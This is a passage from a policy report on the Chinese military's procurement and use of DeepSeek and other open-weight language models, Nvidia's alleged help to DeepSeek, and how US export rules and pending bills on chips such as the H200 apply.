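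In the same week, Reuters published its own review, carried by The Jerusalem Post, of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. The two studies are not fully independent, because Jamestown gave Reuters its report before publication. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen, or establish whether all the products described had been built.

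Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has the largest collection. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to help select and translate the documents, and checked a subset by hand. Most of the requests they reviewed had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which they took as a sign that the PLA was experimenting. They warned that the requests do not show whether any proposal led to a working system that the PLA adopted. Outsiders cannot easily check the study because the documents are no longer online and it does not cite them individually.

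Probasco and colleagues mention that the PLA was requesting DeepSeek's models. Their collection ends in December 2024, so some units may have shown interest before R1 made the company famous and before the date of Haver's first document. Such early interest would bear on Moolenaar's claim that DeepSeek looked entirely civilian while Nvidia was helping it. But a notice naming a freely available model would still have been a weak warning sign, because the model's developer may not have known about the notice.

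In April 2026, CSET published more recent examples in McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which describes the first four requests in the table below. The other four come from a joint investigation by Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), as summarised in the IANS news agency report *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

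| Date of notice | What the PLA unit wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A cyber range in Anhui province | DeepSeek and others |
| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
| Not given | A command system for a cluster of unmanned vehicles | DeepSeek |
| Not given | Propaganda and "psychological attack" systems | DeepSeek |
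| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Models for writing software and building AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| July 2026 | A cyber range | DeepSeek |

A cyber range is a closed computer environment where people practise attacking and defending networks. The unit asked for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" in both cyber-range notices. Because the wording is so similar, the second notice may be another attempt to buy the same system, or a later stage of the same project.

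The requests range from clerical work to drone command, and the mix of models seems to have changed. In 2025 Reuters found DeepSeek named far more often than Qwen, but three of the four later notices name Qwen as well. The sample is much too small to establish a trend, though it shows units treating the models as interchangeable for some tasks.

McFaul and Bresnick said a fuller study of the PLA's language-model purchases would follow in the next few months. It was not among the reports CSET published in September 2026.

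### Who wins the contracts

Private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools that Cheung and Lau traced. The same pattern holds for military AI in general. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covered 338 organisations that had won AI-related contracts from the PLA. Close to three-quarters were newer kinds of supplier that reported no state ownership, according to *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Sun, 2026).

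Many of these companies are integrators. They take a model that someone else trained, install it on servers, connect it to the customer's data and add software for a particular task. None of the contracts that Cheung and Lau describe went to DeepSeek itself.

One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, an information technology company with 266 employees in China's coal belt. The company has clearance for classified projects, and its other defence customers include the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. But on February 8, 2026, the PLA banned it from all military procurement for a year for submitting falsified documents in a bid. Sun concludes that the number of contracts is a poor measure of what the PLA can do, since a company that wins by exaggerating may deliver much less than it promised.

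Sun overstates the number of DeepSeek-specific tenders that Jamestown examined. He writes that there were hundreds, but Cheung and Lau reported dozens. According to Reuters, Cheung had analysed several hundred tenders in all.

### Trials and reported use

The best evidence of actual use concerns military hospitals. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) relays a *South China Morning Post* report of March 23, 2025, that the hospitals had used DeepSeek to suggest treatment plans to doctors. The information came from the PLA's Central Theatre Command, which is responsible for defending Beijing. The defence mobilisation office in Nanjing had also issued a manual on using DeepSeek to help plan emergency evacuations. The FDD brief called battlefield deployment perhaps "a distant ambition".

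TRS, a Chinese data company, said in its annual report for 2024 that it had built a model for analysing publicly available intelligence, and indicated that its customers included two PLA universities and "multiple defense departments". The company had based its underlying system on a DeepSeek model since April 2024. If the date is right, a military supplier was using DeepSeek's technology eight months before V3 came out. Haver judged from this that the PLA was probably using DeepSeek for intelligence, but warned that companies selling such tools have reason to exaggerate.

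A senior official at the Shenyang institute that designs Chinese fighter jets said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek, and praised its potential for aeronautical research. The institute belongs to a state-owned manufacturer that supplies the PLA but is not part of it.

Reports about combat are much harder to interpret. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a vehicle that could do combat-support work autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour, and Communist Party officials promoted it as an example of China's use of DeepSeek. DeepSeek's R1 model had come out only weeks earlier, which left Norinco little time to build and test a vehicle around it. More likely, the vehicle used an older DeepSeek model or had DeepSeek added late in development. Norinco did not answer Reuters' questions about its military use of AI.

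Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify this. The speed suggests that DeepSeek did only a small part of the work. At the top speed Nvidia advertised for R1 on a server with eight H200s, R1 would produce about 186,000 tokens in 48 seconds, or 19 per scenario. The university must have used many such servers, a much smaller model, or ordinary simulation software for most of the assessment.

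Reuters also found a patent filing by Beihang University, known for its military aviation research, on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to target small, slow aircraft. A patent filing does not show that anyone has flown the system.

### Support and doubts among Chinese military researchers

PLA researchers who favour DeepSeek mainly value how little computing it needs. Experts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) argue that it could work on drones and other equipment that loses contact with a data centre, and could combine radar, satellite and drone data in electronic warfare. Others stress that it runs on Chinese chips.

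Some of the papers' claims are doubtful. Cheung and Lau cite one paper's claim that DeepSeek is an eighth the size of GPT-4, and another's that training it took about 40% less energy than training models of that class. OpenAI has published neither GPT-4's size nor the energy used to train it. The papers show that military academics are enthusiastic about DeepSeek, but they are poor evidence of how well it works.

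The sceptics raise more practical problems. Authors at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy wrote that R1 is too large for small autonomous platforms. They preferred "the more compact V3 variant", as Cheung and Lau call it, but warned that it reasons less deeply and sometimes proposes over-aggressive targets. But V3 and R1 have the same number of parameters, so the authors or their translators may have confused V3 with the much smaller models DeepSeek released alongside R1. Other defence institutes reported uneven response times, results that were hard to reproduce when networks were under stress, and tests with too few samples.

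Intelligence specialists had similar doubts about language models before R1. In 2024, researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and civilian universities wrote that current models made up too much information to be used directly in open-source intelligence. Many PLA authors want the technology but with people checking its output, which is consistent with the small, short projects in the CSET data.

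### Police use

Chinese police are testing DeepSeek to combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers at the scene. Police journals also describe more ambitious uses, such as using traffic, online behaviour and population data to predict where trouble will occur. Cheung and Lau write that most of these applications are still pilots and that police mostly use DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

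Their evidence for that last point is thin. They cite Minxin Pei's *The Sentinel State*, a 2024 book on Chinese surveillance. The book can support their remark that local policing relies heavily on manpower, but not a claim about how police used DeepSeek in 2025. The conclusion is still plausible, because drafting text is the task language models do most reliably.

They also describe police adding DeepSeek to video surveillance to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds in real time. V3 and R1 process only text, so a surveillance system would need another model to recognise people in the video. DeepSeek could then summarise the results or answer an officer's questions about them. Chinese police had facial recognition long before DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's main contribution may be to make the collected data easier to search.

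Officials continue to encourage AI use, and CSET has translated a guide that urges Chinese governments to use AI models to speed up paperwork and improve surveillance. The evidence on police use is still less detailed than the evidence on the PLA, and there is no comparable count of police purchases.

### What open weights change

Because DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, a PLA unit can run one without the company's help, permission or knowledge. An engineer downloads the files, copies them to servers on a military network and installs free software to run them. Nothing the staff type goes back to DeepSeek. The unit can also train the model further on its own documents. The May 2026 request, for example, was for four companies' models on a network without internet access.

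PLA researchers had already done the same with an American model, Meta's Llama. In June 2024, the Academy of Military Science researchers Haver cites and their civilian colleagues described adapting it for military intelligence. Their use of Llama did not make Meta a supplier to the PLA. Likewise, a notice that names DeepSeek is not evidence that DeepSeek took part in the project.

DeepSeek's original licence for V3 prohibited military use. A month later, the company released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use the model for any purpose. Even a licence that banned military use would have been hard to enforce against the PLA.

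In October 2025 a US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided, and will likely continue to provide, support" to Chinese military and intelligence operations. A senior official at the department had made the same accusation to Reuters in June, adding that the support went beyond access to DeepSeek's open models, which anyone can download, and included technology services for PLA research institutions.

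The department may have classified evidence, but the evidence officials have cited in public is weak. The official who spoke in June cited more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in military procurement records. Haver had published the same figure days earlier, so the official was probably repeating her count. That count includes duplicates and does not show any dealings with DeepSeek. Stronger evidence would be a contract with the company, work by its engineers on a military system, or PLA access to an unreleased model.

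The joint House investigation reported direct contact between the Chinese military and Zhipu, another AI company. People associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026, according to IANS. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the military and Zhipu, and did not describe what the visitors discussed. The House Homeland Security Committee report has an annex on Zhipu and this branch of the PLA but no comparable one on DeepSeek, though it also has a classified annex.

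Open weights therefore weaken the accusation against DeepSeek far more than they weaken the claim that the PLA benefits from its work. Military users can get the same model as anyone else, whether or not the company wants them to. Punishing DeepSeek would do little to stop this, because the PLA has DeepSeek's existing models and plenty of alternatives. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, points out that most Chinese AI laboratories now publish their models' weights.

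### Whether the PLA needs American chips

Nvidia says China's military has enough domestic chips and no reason to depend on American ones. Some of the evidence supports this. 100 Trust bases its computing systems mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips, and advertises their Chinese origin. Landship, which installs AI in military vehicles including Norinco's, says its target-recognition system also uses Huawei chips. McFaul and Bresnick found that many PLA requests require domestic technology.

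The preference for Chinese hardware is partly political. Beijing has pressed companies to buy Chinese, and Sun suggests that using Huawei's chips may have become an unofficial condition for winning state contracts. US export controls have also pushed suppliers toward Chinese hardware. A company that uses Huawei chips can sell to the PLA without showing that they are as good as Nvidia's.

PLA units have also kept asking for American chips. McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, and give three examples:

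- In July 2024, a unit wanted 10 million core hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s.
- In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for work with DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B.
- In July 2025, a unit asked for a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system".

The first request is the weakest evidence of demand for restricted chips, because a supplier could have met it with V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. The H20 request came when exporting that chip required a US licence. But Nvidia had sold billions of dollars' worth of H20s to China earlier that year, so a Chinese dealer could have had some in stock.

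The H100 request is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's claim. The Commerce Department had banned exports of that chip to China in September 2022, so a supplier would probably have had to find smuggled units or another irregular source. If equally useful Chinese chips were plentiful, the laboratory had little reason to ask for chips that were so hard to get. It may have wanted H100s because they were faster, or because its software already ran on Nvidia chips.

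The laboratory planned to model how objects appear to infrared and electromagnetic sensors. A few H100s would be enough for its two language models to answer questions, since a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format and each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The laboratory probably wanted sixteen so that it could also train the models further, serve many users or run other simulations. McFaul and Bresnick do not report whether it got the chips.

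Reuters looked at patent applications from the previous two years by academics at NUDT and the "Seven Sons", a group of Chinese universities with a history of defence research. It found 35 that referred to Nvidia's A100 and 15 that referred to Huawei's Ascend. In June 2025 a PLA Rocket Force university also filed a patent for a target-detection system that it said it had trained on A100s.

Nvidia chips may appear most often in the patents partly because of old purchases. Researchers write up work done months or years earlier, on hardware they may have bought before that. Reuters could not determine whether the A100s had reached China before the export controls. A laboratory that now buys only Huawei chips could still be filing patents based on A100s.

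Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, replied that reusing small numbers of old chips raised no security concern, and that military use of restricted products "would be a nonstarter, without support, software, or maintenance". But the patents show that military-linked researchers have used A100s, and much of Nvidia's software is free to download. Rizzo's argument is also hard to reconcile with the defence that Nvidia's help for DeepSeek was ordinary business. If support matters so much to what a customer can do with a chip, the support Nvidia gave DeepSeek may have mattered too.

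Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads an NUDT research centre, told Reuters in 2024 that US restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". That is probably about right for the PLA as a whole, which wants American chips for some research but can do a good deal without them. McFaul and Bresnick could not tell from the documents how many American chips the PLA uses, so it remains unproven that the PLA needs them. But Huang's prediction that the Chinese military would avoid American chips was wrong.

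### How the PLA benefits from American chips

The PLA can buy American chips for its own use, as in the requests for H100s and H20s. It can also use models that a civilian company trained on American chips, which is the subject of Moolenaar's argument about DeepSeek.

The PLA's own purchases look far too small for training a leading model. Sixteen H100s would take about 20 years to supply the 2.788 million GPU hours used to train V3, assuming an H100 did as much work per hour as DeepSeek's H800s. A purchase of that size is useful for running or adapting a finished model, but the PLA depends on companies such as DeepSeek for the model itself. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models.

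They conclude that limiting the computing power of Chinese companies would also slow the military. The argument is stronger for cyber attacks and drone coordination, where better models might matter a great deal, than for translating documents or drafting reports, which a model from 2024 can already do well enough. The gap between Chinese and American models is also not large to begin with. The Pentagon's annual report on China's military, as quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), found that Chinese progress on language models in 2024 had "narrowed the performance gap" with the United States.

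Nvidia's help to DeepSeek in 2024 has little to do with the PLA's own chip purchases. A PLA unit that obtains an H100 can use it whether or not Nvidia helped DeepSeek. At most, the unit might run DeepSeek's published software a little faster because of that help.

Nvidia's help could matter more for DeepSeek's models, but probably not much more. If Nvidia had doubled the speed of an operation that took a tenth of V3's training time, that would have saved DeepSeek about three days. No public evidence suggests that Nvidia did all the software work that made V3's training faster. Even if it had, without that work DeepSeek would have released V3 about five months later or trained a smaller model.

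The H800s themselves were probably more important than Nvidia's help, though DeepSeek may have been able to do without them. It shared a cluster of 10,000 A100s with High-Flyer, and each A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second in BF16. At a fifth of that speed, the whole cluster could have done V3's main training in about ten weeks. This estimate is optimistic, since the A100s had slower links and less support for low-precision arithmetic, and High-Flyer needed some of them. But it suggests that chips bought before the export controls could have produced a similar model.

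PLA researchers also praise DeepSeek's finished models for running on modest hardware, including Huawei's Ascend chips, whereas Moolenaar claims that Nvidia helped make training more efficient. Training a model faster on Nvidia's H800s does not make it any easier to run on an Ascend chip. V3 can run on modest hardware mainly because of its mixture-of-experts design and latent attention, to which a chipmaker could have contributed little.

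The model in the H100 request has an even looser connection to V3's training. "DeepSeek-70B" is most likely a smaller model that DeepSeek published with R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek made that smaller model by further training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model on answers generated by R1. If this is the model in the request, Meta had done most of the training on its own American chips, and Nvidia's help could have contributed only indirectly, through R1's answers.

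Chinese military researchers can also learn from American models without DeepSeek. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems for defence work (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). Those models are not open-weight, so keeping a model's weights private does not prevent the PLA from benefiting from it.

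Some of Nvidia's help may still have an effect, even though V3 is out of date. DeepSeek built V4's training software on V3's, so any improvement Nvidia's engineers made to the older software could have carried over. The PLA could then benefit from that work when it adopts DeepSeek's newer models.

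## What US export rules say about chips, technical help and military users

In 2024, US export rules placed no general restriction on American companies helping a civilian Chinese AI developer write faster software. Nvidia could still have broken the rules by, for example, knowingly servicing smuggled chips or sharing controlled design information, but Moolenaar alleges no violation in his letter. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales limits what buyers may do with the models they train, but only if those buyers provide computing to others. A civilian laboratory could therefore probably publish a model trained on H200s without breaking any condition, even if the PLA then used it.

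### Items, information and services

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces, mainly control the movement of "items", meaning hardware, software and technology. Technology here is information for developing, making or using a product, and a company can export it in an email or a conversation. Companies need no licence unless the regulations expressly require one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions* lists ten kinds of conduct that do, and five of them bear on Nvidia and DeepSeek:

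- exporting a listed item to a country for which it needs a licence (Prohibition One)
- knowingly supplying an item to a prohibited user or for a prohibited use (Five)
- supporting certain weapons programmes or military-intelligence bodies (Seven)
- breaking the terms of a licence (Nine)
- dealing in or servicing an item while knowing that someone has broken the rules in connection with it (Ten)

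In October 2023, the US began requiring a licence to export the H800 to China. BIS also controls transfers between users inside China, so a Chinese company that resold its H800s after that date may have needed a licence. A company that already owned the chips lawfully could keep using them.

Published information is outside the regulations. Nvidia's staff could therefore direct DeepSeek to a public manual or an open software library without a licence.

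Technical advice is harder to classify, because an engineer who suggests a better setting may not export any item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates services through a separate rule on the activities of "U.S. persons", which covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires them to have a licence to support nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes in many countries. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended this requirement to support for foreign military-intelligence bodies, including China's. "Support" includes any service a person knows "may assist or benefit" one of these programmes or bodies.

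This list does not include training a language model or helping an ordinary military unit. A PLA hospital, for example, is not a military-intelligence body, so the services rule alone would not have barred an American engineer from advising the hospital on how to run DeepSeek. Other rules might have covered any hardware or software the engineer supplied.

BIS has chosen to restrict some kinds of technical support. The same rule, for example, limits the servicing of certain equipment at advanced chip factories in China. BIS can also notify a company that a particular activity needs a licence because it might support one of the listed users, but Moolenaar mentions no such notice about DeepSeek.

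In July 2024, five months before DeepSeek released V3, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), which would have extended the services rule to defined military end users, intelligence end users and military production. Congress had already given BIS power over Americans' activities relating to "specific foreign military, security, or intelligence services". The text in force in August 2026 still did not include the proposed additions.

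Even the wider rule would probably not have covered DeepSeek. By Moolenaar's own account, the company looked civilian at the time, so Nvidia would have had no reason to apply for a licence.

### Three kinds of help Nvidia could have given

It was most likely lawful for Nvidia to help DeepSeek tune code for H800s bought before the October 2023 controls. DeepSeek would have owned the chips legally, and the services rule did not cover civilian AI work. If Nvidia's engineers wrote a kernel and sent it to DeepSeek, they exported software, and the restrictions on it would depend on how the control list classified it. The list generally controls tools for designing or making chips more tightly, but a program that multiplies matrices is not such a tool.

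A separate rule on supercomputers can apply to chips that are otherwise free to export. In July 2025, Moolenaar cited "growing evidence" that Chinese companies were violating the rule by using H20s to build supercomputers (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). One of its thresholds is 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within a set volume of space. If an H800 matches the H100's 67 trillion operations per second, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 reach about 137 quadrillion, below that threshold. The 10,000 H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate would exceed it if DeepSeek had put them in one compact cluster.

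Nvidia would have taken a greater legal risk by tuning the same code for H800s that DeepSeek acquired after the controls took effect. BIS was refusing most licences for such chips, so a later purchase was probably unlawful. Under Prohibition Ten, Nvidia could not "otherwise service" the chips if it knew the purchase was unlawful. The regulations treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a company that ignores obvious signs of a violation can still be liable.

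Replacing a faulty H800 plainly counts as servicing a chip, but it is unclear whether tuning software does. Rewriting a program that runs on the chip leaves the hardware unchanged, but BIS could argue that it services the chip "in part", which the prohibition also covers. An engineer who logged in to the cluster to test the new code would be using the chips, which the prohibition explicitly covers.

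If Nvidia's staff had told DeepSeek about the H800's imprecise running totals before that detail was published, they would have exported technology, even if DeepSeek had promised to keep it confidential. They would have needed a licence if the control list covered that information for China.

The list usually treats information for developing or producing a chip more strictly than information for using it. Some details fit both categories, such as the layout of a chip's registers, which helps a programmer write faster code but could also interest a competitor's chip designers. Nobody can classify what Nvidia shared without knowing exactly what it was.

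Moolenaar's letter for the Select Committee on the CCP leaves out most of the facts that would decide these cases. He does not say when DeepSeek got its H800s, what Nvidia's staff knew about the purchases, or whether they sent code or confidential information. He also does not say where they worked, which matters because a Chinese citizen employed in China by a Chinese subsidiary of Nvidia may not be a "U.S. person." He concedes that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist, which rules out the simplest way the help could have been illegal.

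### The terms of the H200 rule

The H200 rule requires exporters to find out much more about their customers than Nvidia had to know about DeepSeek. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), every sale still needs a licence, and officials can refuse one even if the exporter meets all the conditions.

The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it uses. The H200, which calculates as fast as the H100, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is about 15,800. Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. A chip must also have been on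 sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia can't design a new chip for China, as it did with the H800, and sell it under this rule.

| Subject | What the exporter must certify or supply |
|---|---|
| Performance | The chip's specifications, with an explanation of any changes since launch |
| American supply | Evidence that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them |
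| Volume | Evidence that China and Macau will get no more than half as much of the product as American customers have received for use at home |
| Military use | Confirmation that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purposes, and that no blacklisted party is involved |
| Remote access | Confirmation that no military or blacklisted user will get it, the buyer's procedures for checking customers, and a list of cloud users linked to China, Russia or six other places |
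| Cloud providers | Promises about who will receive models trained on the chips |
| Physical security | A description of how the buyer will protect the chips |
| Testing | Confirmation that an independent laboratory will check each shipment in the United States |

The volume limit is cumulative. If American customers had received one million H200s since the chip's launch, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 to China. Filling the orders for more than two million that Moolenaar cited in January would require sales of at least four million to American customers.

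The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch, and it checks only whether the chips perform as described. The testing therefore prevents Nvidia from shipping a stronger chip than BIS approved, but does not check who will use it.

The 25% tariff is separate from the BIS rule, and the government collects it when the chips arrive in the United States from Taiwan for testing. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for shipments from other countries, so Nvidia cannot easily avoid the tariff by sending chips straight from Taiwan. The tariff exempts some chips, including those for American data centres and start-ups, according to JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*.

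In the letter published by the Senate Finance Committee, Wyden and Neal said this arrangement appeared to be an "unconstitutional export tax". The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration's best reply is that it taxes the chips as they enter the country, but critics can answer that these chips enter only to be exported. The dispute affects the government's right to a share of the sales but not the safeguards against military use.

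### A civilian laboratory publishes its model

Suppose that a Chinese AI laboratory with no military customers applies through Nvidia for 2,000 H200s.

1. Nvidia certifies that the chips are not for a military user or purpose. This is true, and BIS grants the licence.
2. The laboratory installs the chips in its own data centre and lets no outsider use them.
3. It trains a language model and publishes the weights.
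4. A PLA unit downloads the model and runs it on Huawei chips to help plan drone flights.

The laboratory probably has not broken any condition. The PLA never received the H200s or had remote access to them, and the published model can run without them. The exporter's certificate was accurate when Nvidia signed it.

BIS might argue that the H200s were for a "military end use", because the regulations' definition covers items that support or contribute to the operation or development of military equipment, and the chips contributed to the model. But the certificate concerns the chips' intended use, and this laboratory bought them to make a civilian product. The argument would be much stronger if the PLA had commissioned the model or the laboratory had trained it mainly for military use.

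The result could change if the laboratory also provides "Infrastructure-as-a-Service", which normally means renting out computing power. The exporter must then verify that the provider will not transfer "model weights trained on the AI commodities" to users not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. The provider must also prevent military users from gaining remote access, even indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips. BIS therefore recognised that the military could benefit from a model without having access to the chips themselves.

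A company like Alibaba, which has a large cloud business and publishes its own models, would face this restriction. It is less certain that DeepSeek would. In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes the service as "including AI model training and inference". If answering customers' questions on a company's own model counts as inference, almost any laboratory with a commercial chatbot would be an infrastructure provider. The new conditions do not define the term.

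They also leave open who counts as an "end user" of model weights. If the term covers anyone who downloads the weights, a laboratory could not list every user in advance and would need BIS's permission to publish. If it covers only the people who use the H200s, publication might be allowed. The first reading fits the apparent purpose better, because a company could otherwise get around the limit by posting the model online.

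BIS could still respond to the PLA's download by refusing the same laboratory's next application for chips. But it could not recall the published model, and the laboratory could keep training on the H200s it already had.

### Why the guidance would be hard to write

The hypothetical shows that Moolenaar's request for guidance addresses a real gap, though a narrower one than he suggests. The most useful first step would be for the Commerce Department to state that a laboratory offering its model to paying customers counts as an infrastructure provider, which would bring many Chinese developers under the existing limit on weights.

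The rule would still not cover a laboratory that offers no such service. BIS would have to amend the rule to cover that laboratory, because guidance can explain an existing condition but should not create a new one. The amendment would face few procedural obstacles, since the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS issue final rules without first asking for public comment.

Deciding what to forbid is harder. BIS could bar every H200 buyer from publishing weights, but that would rule out sales to Chinese laboratories whose business depends on open models. It could let buyers publish under a licence that prohibits military use, but the PLA could ignore the licence. Or it could hold buyers responsible whenever the military adopted their models, but then no laboratory that published a model could safely promise to comply.

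BIS would also have to decide which models count as trained on the H200s. A developer might train a model on Huawei chips and use H200s only for final adjustments or to generate training data. Officials could not readily tell from the published weights which chips had produced them. A ban on publication also would not prevent a Chinese agency from demanding a private copy.

### Bills in Congress

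Congress has spent more effort on controlling chips than on controlling the models trained on them. On April 22, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 22 bills, most of them on export controls, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Moolenaar welcomed the votes. These bills bear most closely on his concerns:

| Bill | Sponsor | Purpose | Vote |
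|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8170, the MATCH Act | Baumgartner | Restrict exports of chipmaking equipment and parts | 36–8 |
| H.R. 8284 | McCaul | Tighten the handling of export licences | 43–1 |
| H.R. 8036 | Baird | Let other departments propose export rules, and have the State Department evaluate military-civil fusion | 25–19 |
| H.R. 8169 | Wagner | Speed up decisions on the Entity List, a US export blacklist | 44–0 |
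| H.R. 8283 | Huizenga | Deter foreign adversaries from copying closed American models | 43–0 |
| H.R. 8287 | Stanton | Require a report on how well chip controls on China work | 43–0 |
| H.R. 6322 | Kean | Reward and protect people who report violations | 43–1 |
| H.R. 5853 | Self | Raise civil penalties | 44–0 |

Rep. Michael McCaul's bill would set a "presumption of denial" for sensitive technology, according to his *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026). If that category included the H200, the bill would reverse the main change BIS made in January. Baird's bill comes closest to Moolenaar's argument about military-civil fusion, and it had the narrowest majority of the 22. Exporters could not determine which buyers to refuse from an evaluation of Chinese policy alone.

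By December, the proposals most likely to become law were the MATCH Act and two bills that the committee had approved earlier in the year. All three were on course to be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott signalled his support for the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them. None was law yet, and Semafor reported that the White House had opposed them as recently as August.

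The AI OVERWATCH Act matters most for the H200. Brian Mast sponsors it in the House and Jim Banks in the Senate, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 a week before Moolenaar's letter (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). The version planned for the defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Faisal also describes language, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in data centres abroad. That language addresses a different problem from the hypothetical, in which the PLA needs no access to American chips once it has the model.

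Another part of the act could cover that case. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill, says it would require that permitted sales not benefit an adversary's military capabilities. Under such a test, officials could consider what the PLA might gain from a buyer's published models, even if the buyer had no military customers. They would then have to decide how much benefit should block a sale. If any benefit did, they would have to refuse almost every laboratory that publishes a capable model, which is the same difficulty that Moolenaar's guidance raises.

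The Chip Security Act, which Bill Huizenga sponsors in the House, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips. The House committee approved it unanimously in March. The bill could help officials discover that a buyer had moved its H200s to a military site, but in the hypothetical the chips never leave the laboratory.

None of these measures would have restricted the help that Moolenaar says Nvidia gave DeepSeek. The MATCH Act covers technical support, but only for chipmaking equipment. Companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China. Congress or BIS could cover AI software in the same way by requiring a licence to help named Chinese developers. That would be easier to follow than a rule that required guessing developers' future military ties, but the government would first have to put a company like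 DeepSeek on the list.

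## Whether the Commerce Department can enforce its conditions

The Commerce Department's record in 2026 supports Moolenaar's fear that it would enforce its H200 conditions poorly. Officials approved sales to companies that the Pentagon links to China's military. They also reportedly halted an inquiry into Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's largest customers in South-East Asia, after hearing from Nvidia. Better enforcement could prevent both problems. It would do much less to stop the PLA from benefiting from DeepSeek's models, as Moolenaar says it has, because anyone can download them.

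### The department's response to Moolenaar

In his January letter, Moolenaar asked for guidance on H200 buyers and a briefing by February 13. It is unclear whether he got either. A briefing would have changed little unless officials also became stricter with licence applications, and there is better evidence on whether they did.

Moolenaar was still calling for "strong safeguards" on November 12 (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). That day Mast asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, to testify before his committee. In *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), Moolenaar, Mast and the House intelligence chairman, Rick Crawford, also urged Congress to pass four export-control bills. A law would bind the department more firmly than guidance it writes for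 itself. But Moolenaar had backed tougher laws before, so his support for these bills is weak evidence that he had given up on guidance.

### Who got H200 licences

The US government approved H200 licences for selected Chinese customers around the time Huang went to Beijing with Trump in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. The licences permitted sales, but Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying, and Nvidia still assumed no sales in China in its forecast.

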